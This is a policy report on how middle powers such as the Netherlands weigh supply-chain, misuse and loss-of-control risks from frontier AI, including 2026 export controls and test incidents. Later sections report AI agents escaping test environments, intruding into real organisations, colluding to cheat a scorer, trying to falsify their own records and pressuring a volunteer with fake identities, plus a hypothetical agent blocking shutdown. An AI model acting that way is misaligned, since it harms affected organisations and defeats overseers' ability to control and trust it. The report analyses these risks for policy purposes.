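# How middle powers without frontier AI labs treat advanced AI in their security strategies

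## Middle powers and three kinds of AI risk

American and Chinese companies build the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) models, which can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks from a short instruction. Policy writers call the leading models at any given time frontier AI. Most other states buy access to these models and have little say in how companies train them. Middle powers, such as the Netherlands, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and the Gulf states, are those that still have enough wealth, market size, technology or diplomatic weight to influence how others build or use AI. Their governments may fear losing access to advanced AI, its use by hostile people, or AI systems that nobody can control. Each fear leads to a different policy, but public documents often do not distinguish between the three fears.

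### Who counts as a middle power

Scholars of international relations have used the term "middle power" for decades without agreeing on a definition. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines AI middle powers by their position in the AI industry rather than by general measures of national rank. A jurisdiction qualifies if no developer headquartered there had trained a model above the threshold in California's 2025 frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), by 30 July 2026, and if its market, regional influence or regulatory record gives it some leverage over how companies deploy models.

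California's threshold is 10^26 operations of training compute, the processing power used to train a model. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run together with any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, two ways of adjusting a model after its first training. Schwab and colleagues chose this test because a model's capabilities take shape in training. A government can license or tax a developer on its own territory, but a government with no developer there encounters the model later and can more readily reach the firms that sell, buy or use it.

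Canada and France are boundary cases. Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral both train and release general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues placed both below 10^26 operations on outside estimates of their compute. In October 2026, after those estimates, Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4, which it calls its largest and most capable model to date. Franzen (2026) reports in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that the company trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. If each chip sustained 10^15 operations a second, a plausible working rate for that hardware, the run came to about 2 × 10^25 operations, or a fifth of the California line. France therefore probably still qualifies as a middle power on this test.

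Compute is only a rough marker of the frontier. Developers seldom publish their figures, so outsiders have to estimate them. A compute threshold can also miss highly capable models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that most of the Claude models the American developer Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* traces part of the problem to newer methods such as distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another. These methods raise capability and can use a good deal of compute that current rules often don't count. Epoch AI's projections also point to the opposite error, which grows over time. As the frontier advances, more models that trail the leaders will cross a fixed threshold, and regulators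 will have to raise it or oversee a growing number of models.

*Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* recommended using compute thresholds as a first filter, which regulators would update and combine with other measures. California's legislators ordered a yearly review of their definition from 2027 and conceded that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks too. Testing for capability instead would not change France's classification for now. The French company Mistral claims parity with the strongest open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A leading Chinese open-weight model, Kimi K3, still trailed the best closed models at cyber tasks when British and American government evaluators tested it in July 2026.

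Other definitions would change which countries count as middle powers. Chatham House, a London research institute, counts countries that cannot compete with the United States and China but still aim to influence how AI develops. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) uses the G20 without the United States and China as a shorthand, which would keep Canada, South Korea and Saudi Arabia but drop the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. Gupta's *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (2026) defines a middle power as a country that has serious ambitions for AI in defence but lacks the means to own all the underlying technology. The compute test has the advantage of identifying the one thing these states have in common, which is that somebody else trains the models. But the sample Schwab and colleagues chose with it covers the Netherlands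 only through European Union law and leaves out Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

### The three risks

Supply-chain risk is the possibility that a state is cut off from, or pressured through, the models, chips, cloud services or energy it gets from abroad. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes access to frontier AI as a privilege that the producing state can withdraw within days, and cites an American export directive of June 2026 that led Anthropic to disable two models worldwide. A supplier can also apply pressure without a complete cut-off. Gupta describes a "soft kill switch", in which the supplier slows the service, lets accuracy slip or substitutes an older version, and the customer cannot easily prove intent. Governments usually answer this risk with sovereign AI, meaning models, data centres or skills that a state can keep using and directing without another state's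 permission. Chatham House considers full self-sufficiency out of reach even for the two leading AI powers.

The Pentagon used the phrase "supply chain risk" in another sense in March 2026, when it gave Anthropic that designation after the company tried to restrict military uses of its model. The Pentagon was treating an American supplier as a danger to the supplier's own government.

Misuse risk is the risk that people or states deliberately use AI to do harm, for example in cyberattacks or weapons development. It depends on human intent, however much of the work the AI does. In a campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, operators whom it linked to the Chinese state got a coding agent to take part by falsely presenting the work as defensive security testing. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the operators then used the agent for an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work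 against roughly thirty organisations. The agent ran with little supervision, but the case counts as misuse because people had set it to spy.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human control, with no clear way to regain it and no hostile person directing them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)*, a scientific assessment written for governments, lists three conditions for it. The systems must have capabilities that could defeat human oversight and a tendency to use them harmfully, and people must deploy the systems where they have the opportunity to do so. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is. Some consider such scenarios implausible, while others think they could end in human extinction.

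Definitions of loss of control also differ on how severe an event must be to qualify. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets a fairly low bar. It says the risk begins where people lose the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control (2025)*. *The Loss of Control Playbook (2025)*, by Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found no common one. Apollo's scheme, summarised in *Signals in the Noise (2026)*, has three grades. "Deviation" covers harm too small to have national consequences, "bounded" loss of control covers severe damage that people can still contain with difficulty, and "strict" loss of control is permanent.

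People can disagree about how to classify an incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk (2026)* lists this as a loss-of-control incident, but Woodward and Rogoyski blame the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test.

### Telling the risks apart

Three questions help show which risk a government is addressing, whatever terms its officials use. The last is often the most revealing, because a government can list every danger in a document but fund work on only one.

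| Question | Supply-chain risk | Misuse risk | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what causes the harm? | A foreign supplier or its government | A person, group or state using AI on purpose | An AI system that nobody has directed to do harm |
| What would count as an incident? | A cut-off, a degraded service or a threat of either | An attack, or preparation for one | A system that evades oversight or that its operators cannot stop |
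| What does the government buy or legislate? | Domestic data centres, second suppliers, access agreements | Cyber defence, intelligence, criminal law | Safety testing, shut-off requirements, incident reporting, alignment research |

A hypothetical case shows why the answers matter. Suppose a grid operator in a middle power runs its control room with an AI agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. The agent relies on an American frontier model. One winter morning, the agent stops following the engineers' instructions, and half a million homes lose power for nine hours. Nobody is hurt.

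Investigators might discover that the agent stopped because Washington had ordered the developer to suspend foreign accounts, which cut off access to the agent's underlying model. The government would then want a fallback model on domestic hardware and a treaty or contract that guarantees access. It might also require every critical operator to prove that it can work without the foreign service.

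They might instead find that intruders had used their own AI system to steal an engineer's password and had then given the agent false orders. In that case the government spends the money on network security and on intelligence work to identify the attackers, and then prosecutes or sanctions them. It may even want more frontier AI from abroad, so that its defenders can find weaknesses before attackers do.

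Or they might find that the agent had acted without an outside order or an intruder. The operator had told it to keep a reliability score high, and it had learned to block any instruction that lowered the score, including the instruction to shut down. A second supplier would be little help, and a domestic model might behave the same way. The government would want independent testing before deployment, a physical way to disconnect the agent, and a requirement that the developer report such behaviour. It would also want the developer to train the model differently, the only one of these remedies that the government cannot order at home.

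A purchase that reduces one risk can increase another. An open-weight model is a sensible precaution against losing access, because nobody can recall a copy the state already holds, but attackers can hold a copy too. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the evaluators who tested Kimi K3 found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

The third version of the blackout also shows why the definition of an incident matters. It would clearly count as one under the European code, because the operators could not shut the system down. SB 53 requires a developer to report a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury, or if the harm reaches the law's threshold for catastrophe, which is death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than a billion dollars of damage. The developer might therefore not have to report a nine-hour blackout to California,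 and the duty would not apply at all if the model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

### Alignment and the four routes to it

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend and accept correction. Some writers also include the aim that systems reflect human values, as *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies (2026)* does. Under either definition, alignment bears most directly on loss of control, which is more likely when a system's goals conflict with what people intended. Alignment does not protect against a cut-off. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient (2026)* adds that even perfectly aligned systems could leave severe risks to society from competition among the people and institutions that use them.

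A state that hosts no frontier developer has four routes by which it might affect alignment:

1. Withholding inputs. A state may control a chokepoint, a step in the AI supply chain with so few suppliers that withholding it would slow everyone else. It could refuse to supply until developers, or their governments, meet a safety condition.
2. Setting market rules. A government, or a bloc such as the European Union, can attach safety conditions to the sale of a model or to its own purchases. The developer may then make the model safer everywhere, or it may write extra documents for that market and leave the model as it was.
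3. Testing and research. Many states now have an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests advanced models or researches their risks. Its staff can find faults and develop better methods, provided that developers give them access and act on the results. *Singapore AISI's The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* includes the assessment of loss-of-control risk among its priorities.
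4. Diplomacy. A state can try to persuade Washington and Beijing to bind their own companies, or organise other states to press for it.

Success on any of these routes would give a state leverage over alignment outcomes, meaning the ability to change how safely developers train, test or release frontier models. Negotiating a guaranteed supply of a model reduces a government's supply-chain risk but does not make the model safer. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that misaligned agents at work inside a developer could influence the training of their successors, and market rules that apply only when a model goes on sale come too late to prevent this. Few governments have tried to regulate earlier stages of development, and Schwab and colleagues found no binding duty outside the European Union for developers to evaluate their models.

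### What a published strategy can show

A published strategy shows what a government is willing to say in public and, if it comes with a budget, what the government funds. Classified assessments may differ. An intelligence service could rank loss of control much higher than the public strategy does, or could have studied the risk and dismissed it, and outside readers couldn't tell which from the few lines the strategy gives it.

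Schwab and colleagues left defence and national-security instruments out of their mapping because states often keep them unpublished, so a researcher who finds none cannot tell whether they are secret or do not exist. General AI laws fill little of this gap. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems that suppliers market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and South Korea's AI law has a comparable exemption, whose limits the government sets by presidential decree.

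A document's legal form can also mislead readers about how binding it is in practice. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates issued its 2026 guidance on AI as soft law, with no statutory duty to follow it, but a bank that ignores the guidance risks losing its licence. Schwab and colleagues learned this from expert review and could not have learned it from the document's wording alone.

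## Three events of 2026 that tested security strategies

In 2026, governments that had written about AI risks in general terms had to respond to specific events. In April, the American developer Anthropic withheld a model from the public because criminals or hostile states could have misused its hacking ability. In June, a US export order led the company to switch off two newer models for all customers worldwide, turning a supply-chain risk into an actual outage. In July and early August, OpenAI, Anthropic and the British government's AI testing body disclosed that models under test had acted against real organisations without being told to, behaviour relevant to the risk of losing control of AI.

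### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown software flaws, nearly all without human guidance. They included flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and one that had gone undetected for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected that attackers with such a model could strike more often and do more damage, and the company did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous uses.

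Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected defenders first, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. All eleven launch partners were based in the United States: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the chip designers Nvidia and Broadcom, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the network-equipment maker Cisco, Apple, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, and Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits.

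Anthropic was already discussing the model with American officials. ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* reported that the Bank of England, the Federal Reserve and the US Treasury had received briefings, while no European Union institution had access. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states then demanded access. According to The Next Web, they had learned that Mythos had found flaws in systems that European banks and governments used every day, and no European institution could see the findings. After a standoff of several weeks, Anthropic agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

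A day later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 new partners in more than fifteen countries, which brought the total to roughly 200. The company declined to name them. Financial News (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, listed fourteen of the countries, including Canada, the Netherlands and South Korea, and named the Korean companies Samsung Electronics, SK hynix and SK Telecom. Singapore and the Gulf states are not among the fourteen, but the list is incomplete, so they may still have been included. A country's presence on the list doesn't mean that its government had access to the model, because Anthropic admitted individual organisations, mostly infrastructure operators and software suppliers, and required each to meet its security conditions first.

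Since October 2026, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three levels of access instead of needing an invitation. But Anthropic still restricts the newest version to organisations it has vetted, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

The April announcement is strong evidence that Mythos Preview can find serious software flaws. Software maintainers patched the flaws that Anthropic described publicly, and by June Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 that they rated high or critical. Anthropic reported no attacks using Mythos Preview, so the announcement is not evidence of misuse. States without access also benefited from the programme, because a patched browser protects its users everywhere, but software that only one government runs would have gone unchecked.

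The defenders' head start was also short. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. Later that month, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reported that its new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on one test of hacking ability. Governments planning against misuse therefore cannot rely on a single developer's restraint for long.

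### The June export-control order

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. The public got Fable 5, which had automated filters that blocked dangerous requests, while only Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. Three days later, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either version.

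Accounts differ on who lost access because the outage affected more people than the order covered. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order against access by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The American government's letter, from Lutnick, likewise required a licence for foreign nationals anywhere in the world and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report reproduced by News Times (2026). The order did not cover Americans, but it took effect immediately, and Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, and left its other models running.

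The US government was worried about misuse because officials had learned that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and had used it to make Fable 5 identify software flaws. Anthropic objected that several weaker models could find the same flaws and that the discovery did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Customers abroad lost access to the model because of an American precaution against misuse.

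Lutnick cited two legal powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The department's export regulations also let it tell a particular company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using those grounds against every foreign person.

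Lawyers mainly dispute whether a person who uses a model over the internet has received an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* extends that reasoning to AI models, because users receive answers but never see the trained parameters. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory might submit enough questions to copy the model's abilities through distillation. The essay argues against this reply on the grounds that the regulations on releasing technology to foreigners already exclude compiled software, even though engineers can take it apart and partly reconstruct it.

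A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, and the government withdrew the controls a week later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026). House members from both parties had already written to ask what standard was behind the decision and whether other developers should expect the same treatment (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

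The restrictions ended in stages. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored the model to some American organisations. He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after nineteen days. When Anthropic announced the end of the controls, it said it was still coordinating with the government on Mythos 5 access for foreign Glasswing partners and the remaining American ones, even though the formal licence requirement had gone.

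Lutnick wrote that the two sides had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026). He used the word in a political sense. A model can meet this condition without being any better at following its users' intentions or accepting correction, and the condition did not include other countries' interests.

OpenAI faced a similar restriction, but without an export order. White House offices asked it to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI agreed, and from 26 June it offered GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI publicly objected to making this process the long-term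 default, partly because it would keep the best tools from cyber defenders and partners abroad. The White House then cleared the model, and Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that OpenAI would make it generally available on 9 July.

That delay lasted thirteen days and cut off no existing service, but it may matter more to foreign governments than its length suggests. A customer can challenge the legal text of an export order in court, as one did in June, but foreign customers have much less to contest when a company voluntarily accepts a request.

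The June order showed that a single letter to a company can end foreign access to a leading model within hours, and that citizens of allied states are not automatically exempt. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported uncertainty among allies whose cyber capabilities had suffered. But the order is poor evidence that Washington would cut off allies to extract concessions, because officials gave a security reason and American users lost the models too. It is also still unknown how much harm a long or complete cut-off would do, since customers could use Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models.

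### Models under test that acted against real systems

Developers and government testers measure a model's hacking ability by setting it exercises in simulated networks. They usually switch off the public version's filters to find out the most the model can do. In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that models in such exercises had reached real targets. OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July, after searching its own records. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its *Incident Report* on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

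| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access during the test | Blocked, but the models broke through | Open by mistake, though the instructions said there was none | Open on purpose |
| Scale | About 700 agents in the main attack, by a later outside count | 6 of 141,006 runs reviewed | 19 actions in 10 of 122 runs |
| Known effect | Intrusion into Hugging Face and use of four accounts on other services | Unauthorised access to three organisations | No resulting harm found |

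AISI gave seven models a hacking challenge and found 19 unsanctioned actions in runs between 25 and 28 July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of them, both in one run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17 in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, although most of the actions were part of a single connected line of activity. In the most serious case, an agent tried to place malicious code in a public software project and invented identities to pressure a volunteer into approving it. The volunteer refused. AISI stopped the tests within about an hour of the first alert.

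Anthropic's much lower count does not mean its models behave better in its own tests. The company searched every run in which a model could have reached the internet, whereas AISI deliberately opened the connection. Some of AISI's instructions also contained errors that made the challenge look impossible to complete within the rules.

The two organisations explain the behaviour differently. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had wrongly told the models that their environment was simulated. That explains much of its evidence, but not all. In four runs, the older model Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's systems and carried on. A newer research model that came to the same conclusion stopped. This gives Anthropic some hope that training helps, though it cautions against generalising from three incidents.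 AISI also found that some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to finish the task properly. It cannot yet tell how far they treated the situation as fictional.

OpenAI's incident was the largest. During a test called ExploitGym, its models escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and has since deactivated. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion.

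OpenAI then let in outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. They spent six days on its premises, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), and received about 1,300 records of agents' work. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings for the week of 7 to 13 July. Around 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work separately, used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that effort, and about 700 of the agents joined it. The reason they stated most often was that they wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. The prototype did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5 per cent of the activity.

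The investigators concluded that the agents had worked persistently to make their cheating look legitimate, including by trying to falsify the records of their own actions. The investigators seldom found signs that an agent specifically wanted to deceive people. The inquiry's agreed scope excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked and how far the breach extended. OpenAI has separately said that agents had used such message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. Axios reports that the researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

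None of these cases meets the full definition of loss of control, because people stopped the agents and could do so again. In Apollo Research's scheme they would probably count as deviation, the mildest grade. But they weaken the objection that the danger is purely theoretical. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, loss of control depends on capability, a harmful tendency and opportunity, and in July all three were present to some degree. The testers had supplied much of the opportunity by removing filters or leaving connections open. Anthropic saw no sign in its cases of a model pursuing its own goal, and the OpenAI agents were pursuing a test score. The incidents show that an agent can do damage while pursuing an assigned goal, but a government cannot infer from them how likely agents are to resist a determined attempt to shut them down.

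Most middle powers also could not observe the incidents directly. The models were tested in a form that ordinary customers could not buy, and one was never for sale. Britain saw the behaviour at first hand because its institute, AISI, had access to Mythos 5 with the filters off. Governments without that access depended on what OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI chose to publish.

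## The Netherlands: AI as an amplifier of existing threats

The Dutch intelligence services see AI mainly as a tool that makes existing adversaries more effective. In December 2024, they judged it very unlikely that AI acting outside human control would affect national security. The cabinet's later strategies give more attention to dependence on foreign suppliers, a concern that grew when the June 2026 export order cut off Dutch users along with everyone else. That summer and autumn, members of parliament from five parties pressed the government on dangers that can arise without a hostile actor.

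### The 2024 threat assessment

*Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Amplified threats in a world full of artificial intelligence") estimates that AI will probably strengthen nearly all existing threats to the Netherlands. The General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD), its military counterpart (MIVD) and the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security (NCTV) wrote the assessment, which attributes the danger to how people use AI rather than to the technology itself. One person can ask a chatbot to summarise a long research report, and another can ask it for phishing emails.

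This conclusion stems partly from the method. The analysts worked through the six interests that Dutch risk assessments use to define national security: territory, physical safety, the economy, the environment, social and political stability, and the international legal order. For each, they looked mainly at how states, hackers, terrorists, extremists and criminals might misuse AI. Because they started from familiar adversaries, they were likely to find that AI worsens familiar threats. They also stated that they had not tried to measure how large a threat AI poses, so the term "amplifier" does not indicate how much worse AI makes existing threats.

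The analysts expected military AI to shift the balance of power if China used it better than Western armed forces did. They found that language models could help hackers pick targets, write fluent phishing emails and produce malicious code, although the effect on actual cyberattacks was not yet clearly visible. They saw no substantial threat from AI to physical safety at the time. On biological weapons, they cited tests by the research organisation RAND in which the models of the day could not help make such a weapon, but also work by other researchers who had used generative AI to develop biologically active proteins unknown in nature. They thought it very likely that al-Qaeda and Islamic State were using AI to produce propaganda, but doubted that this would radicalise more people.

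In July 2024, the AIVD, the MIVD and the national police helped disrupt a Russian influence campaign that used AI to create fake profiles on X.

Later events have supported the amplifier thesis on cyberattacks. The assessment mentioned experts' fears that attacks could become fully automated in the future. Within a year, Anthropic disclosed the Chinese-linked spying campaign, in which AI multiplied what human operators could do, much as the Dutch services had predicted.

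### Why the services discounted loss of control

In the assessment's introduction, the services wrote that AI will not solve every problem and will certainly not mean the end of humanity. They gave their reasons in one paragraph of section 3.2, near the end.

That paragraph begins with two ways some experts fear AI could take control. People might increasingly leave important decisions to AI systems, or the systems might seek to extend their own influence. Systems would be harder to control if they could survive on their own and could copy and modify themselves. The services said no system could do this in 2024, but they did not rule it out entirely because recent research had shown advanced models performing some of the relevant tasks. They described the whole idea as contested and considered the chance that it would affect national security very small for now. They expected the main influence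 in the coming years to come from malicious people pursuing their own goals.

In an earlier chapter, the services gave some background to this judgement. They wrote that no existing model matched human intelligence in all areas and that most experts thought it an open question whether any ever would, though some technology entrepreneurs expected such a model soon.

This was a reasonable way to rank threats in late 2024. The services have limited staff and had to weigh a disputed future danger against Russian campaigns already under way. Many precautions against hackers, such as patching software quickly and monitoring networks for unusual activity, would also help against an AI agent acting without human direction.

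It is weaker as a forecast. The argument that no current system can escape control holds only while systems stay roughly as they are, and the same authors expected AI to keep growing more powerful, perhaps exponentially once AI helped to build new AI. The Dutch sentence also mixes two time frames. It gives the chance "for now" that loss of control could affect national security "at some point", so a reader could take it as a description of 2024 or as a prediction about the next decade. The claim about the end of humanity has no separate argument, and the evidence in section 3.2 might justify "very unlikely" but not "certainly not".

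The services did recognise that AI could cause harm without a hostile user. In their conclusion, they warned that careless development or use could accidentally damage national security, with effects ranging from discriminatory decisions to the failure of vital processes. They also called it a serious and possibly dangerous shortcoming that nobody understands how modern language models reach their outputs. The imagined blackout, in which a power-grid agent learns to block the order to shut down, would be an accident of this kind. But the services attributed such failures to carelessness in the organisations that use AI, and treated them separately from the question of control.

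### Dependence before the June order

In Section 2.3 of the assessment, on economic security, the services anticipated much of the later debate on access. They wrote that as companies and public bodies adopt AI, the country comes to depend on the firms and states that supply and maintain it. Suppliers could eventually harm the Dutch economy if the government refused their demands. Europe already relied on large technology companies for the newest AI software, and those companies largely controlled whether it stayed available and reliable.

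The services' main examples of corporate pressure were about democratic rules. A government that depends on a supplier may find it harder to insist on strict privacy standards, free expression or equal treatment. The services cited the conflict between X and Brazil's Supreme Court as a case of a company contesting a state's view of democratic freedoms.

They named China as their example of pressure from foreign governments, since its intelligence services can compel companies to cooperate. They described espionage, the collection of personal data to put pressure on diaspora communities and, in the most extreme case, sabotage of vital processes through AI built into critical infrastructure. They did not discuss an ally suddenly withdrawing service. They came closest in their conclusion, where they predicted that the great powers would use every opportunity to build up AI knowledge and deny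 it to others.

The June order therefore matched their warning in its mechanism, though not in its motive, since Washington asked the Netherlands for nothing in return.

### The strategies of 2025 and 2026

A year after the assessment, the cabinet replied to advice on AI from the Advisory Council on International Affairs, which advises the government on foreign policy. In the reply, published by the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025), the cabinet wrote that the race between the United States and China was redefining global power relations. It said both countries were investing enormous sums to be the first to reach a breakthrough such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human abilities in every area, and then to keep their dominance.

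The intelligence services had mentioned AGI mostly to say that it did not exist and might never exist. The cabinet now shifted the emphasis, treating AGI as something the great powers were competing to develop. The danger it described in this passage was that another state would develop AGI first. It did not commit itself to a date or to the view that AGI would be hard to control.

The International AI Strategy went to parliament on 3 July 2026, two days after Fable 5 returned to the market. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary responsible for the digital economy, summarised its aims in answers to parliament the following month. The strategy aims for AI to strengthen Dutch and European prosperity and competitiveness. It also aims to make the Netherlands and Europe more autonomous and resilient in the AI supply chain, and to keep the development and use of AI in line with Dutch values, human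 rights and *veiligheid*. *Veiligheid* can mean "safety" or "security", so it can cover protection against hackers, the reliability of a model or both. The stated aim therefore does not show how much weight the strategy gives to loss of control.

Aerdts also said that the cabinet had set out the importance of access to advanced models in the International Security Strategy 2026–2030, the AI strategy and an August 2025 letter on digital autonomy. Access is therefore now part of the country's general security policy as well as its technology policy.

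On 6 November 2026, the cabinet published a broader vision for AI in Dutch society. *Cabinet sets out AI plan, seeks partners beyond US and China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reports that the 28-page letter was meant to help the country benefit from AI, control its reliance on foreign powers and strengthen national security. The Kabinet (2026) opened the letter by stating that AI could profoundly change society, the economy, the labour market, government and national security, and that this change was already well under way. According to the letter, the choices made now would determine how much influence the Netherlands kept over the technology's development and use.

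The same day, the cabinet responded to two outside publications that wanted it to move faster: a national "AI Deltaplan" with concrete recommendations, and Europe 2031, a scenario about what could happen if Europe's AI strategy lacked ambition. The *Reactie op het AI Deltaplan en het rapport Europe2031* (2026) described their shared message as a need to act now if the Netherlands and Europe were to keep control of their own future. "Control" here means political and economic self-determination. A European model could give the Netherlands more self-determination and still be as difficult to supervise as an American one.

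### The government's answers on the June order

Parliament first asked about the June order while it was still in force. On 25 June, Laurens Dassen, leader of the small pro-European party Volt, asked whether the export ban would seriously damage Dutch competitiveness. Five days later, Aerdts (2026) pointed out in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Dassen over AI* that Anthropic had suspended access for all users, including Americans.

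On 31 August, Aerdts answered a much longer set of 23 questions, also on behalf of the foreign minister. She said that the cabinet had received no advance notice of the order and that Europe had no alternative on the level of Fable or Mythos. Asked whether she agreed that Washington had shown it could switch access on and off to exert geopolitical pressure, she confirmed that the Netherlands depended on American suppliers for the most advanced AI and said the events made it urgent to build up European and Dutch capacity. She did not endorse the claim about pressure.

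Aerdts expected little direct economic damage, because the restrictions had ended and Dutch companies could still choose among enough high-quality models. That is plausible for a nineteen-day outage of two models from one developer. But the question also mentioned OpenAI and Google, and her estimate covered only a ban on "an individual AI model". An order that applied to all American developers at once would remove most of the alternatives her estimate relies on. She acknowledged that similar decisions could have a different effect in future.

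She saw open models as a partial fallback. She argued that they were approaching the most advanced closed models, and that much of what a system can do comes from its "harness", the software around the model that lets it use tools and carry out tasks. A good harness could therefore make up for part of the gap between a freely available model and a better closed one. She added that nobody could be sure how this market would develop or what role open models would play in it.

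The 2024 assessment describes a July 2023 experiment in which researchers altered an open model so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon but otherwise worked normally. A state that falls back on a downloaded model therefore has to find out whether somebody has tampered with it.

As long as Europe lacks its own frontier models, Aerdts wanted to work with EU partners and other like-minded middle powers (she used the English term) on access to the capabilities they need. She set conditions for that access on safety, reliability and fundamental rights.

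On cyber defence, Aerdts wrote that independent research showed defenders often did not need a frontier model to find software flaws, but that companies without access to one might in the longer run become worse at finding and repairing flaws than companies that had it. The government had already made the first point on 1 June, when Van Weel and Aerdts (2026) answered questions about reports that outsiders had gained access to Mythos. Aerdts also advised restraint in relying on a non-European model, because it could create a new dependency. The cabinet therefore wants access to the best foreign models but is wary of Dutch defenders becoming dependent on them.

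The answers leave preparation for another cut-off largely to the organisations it would affect. A new Cybersecurity Act, in force since 15 August 2026, requires operators of critical infrastructure and government bodies to manage the risks to their networks and to keep a continuity plan. If they use frontier models, the plan must account for losing them. Aerdts rejected having the state write exit strategies for these organisations, since each knows its own systems best. The National Cyber Security Centre offers advice.

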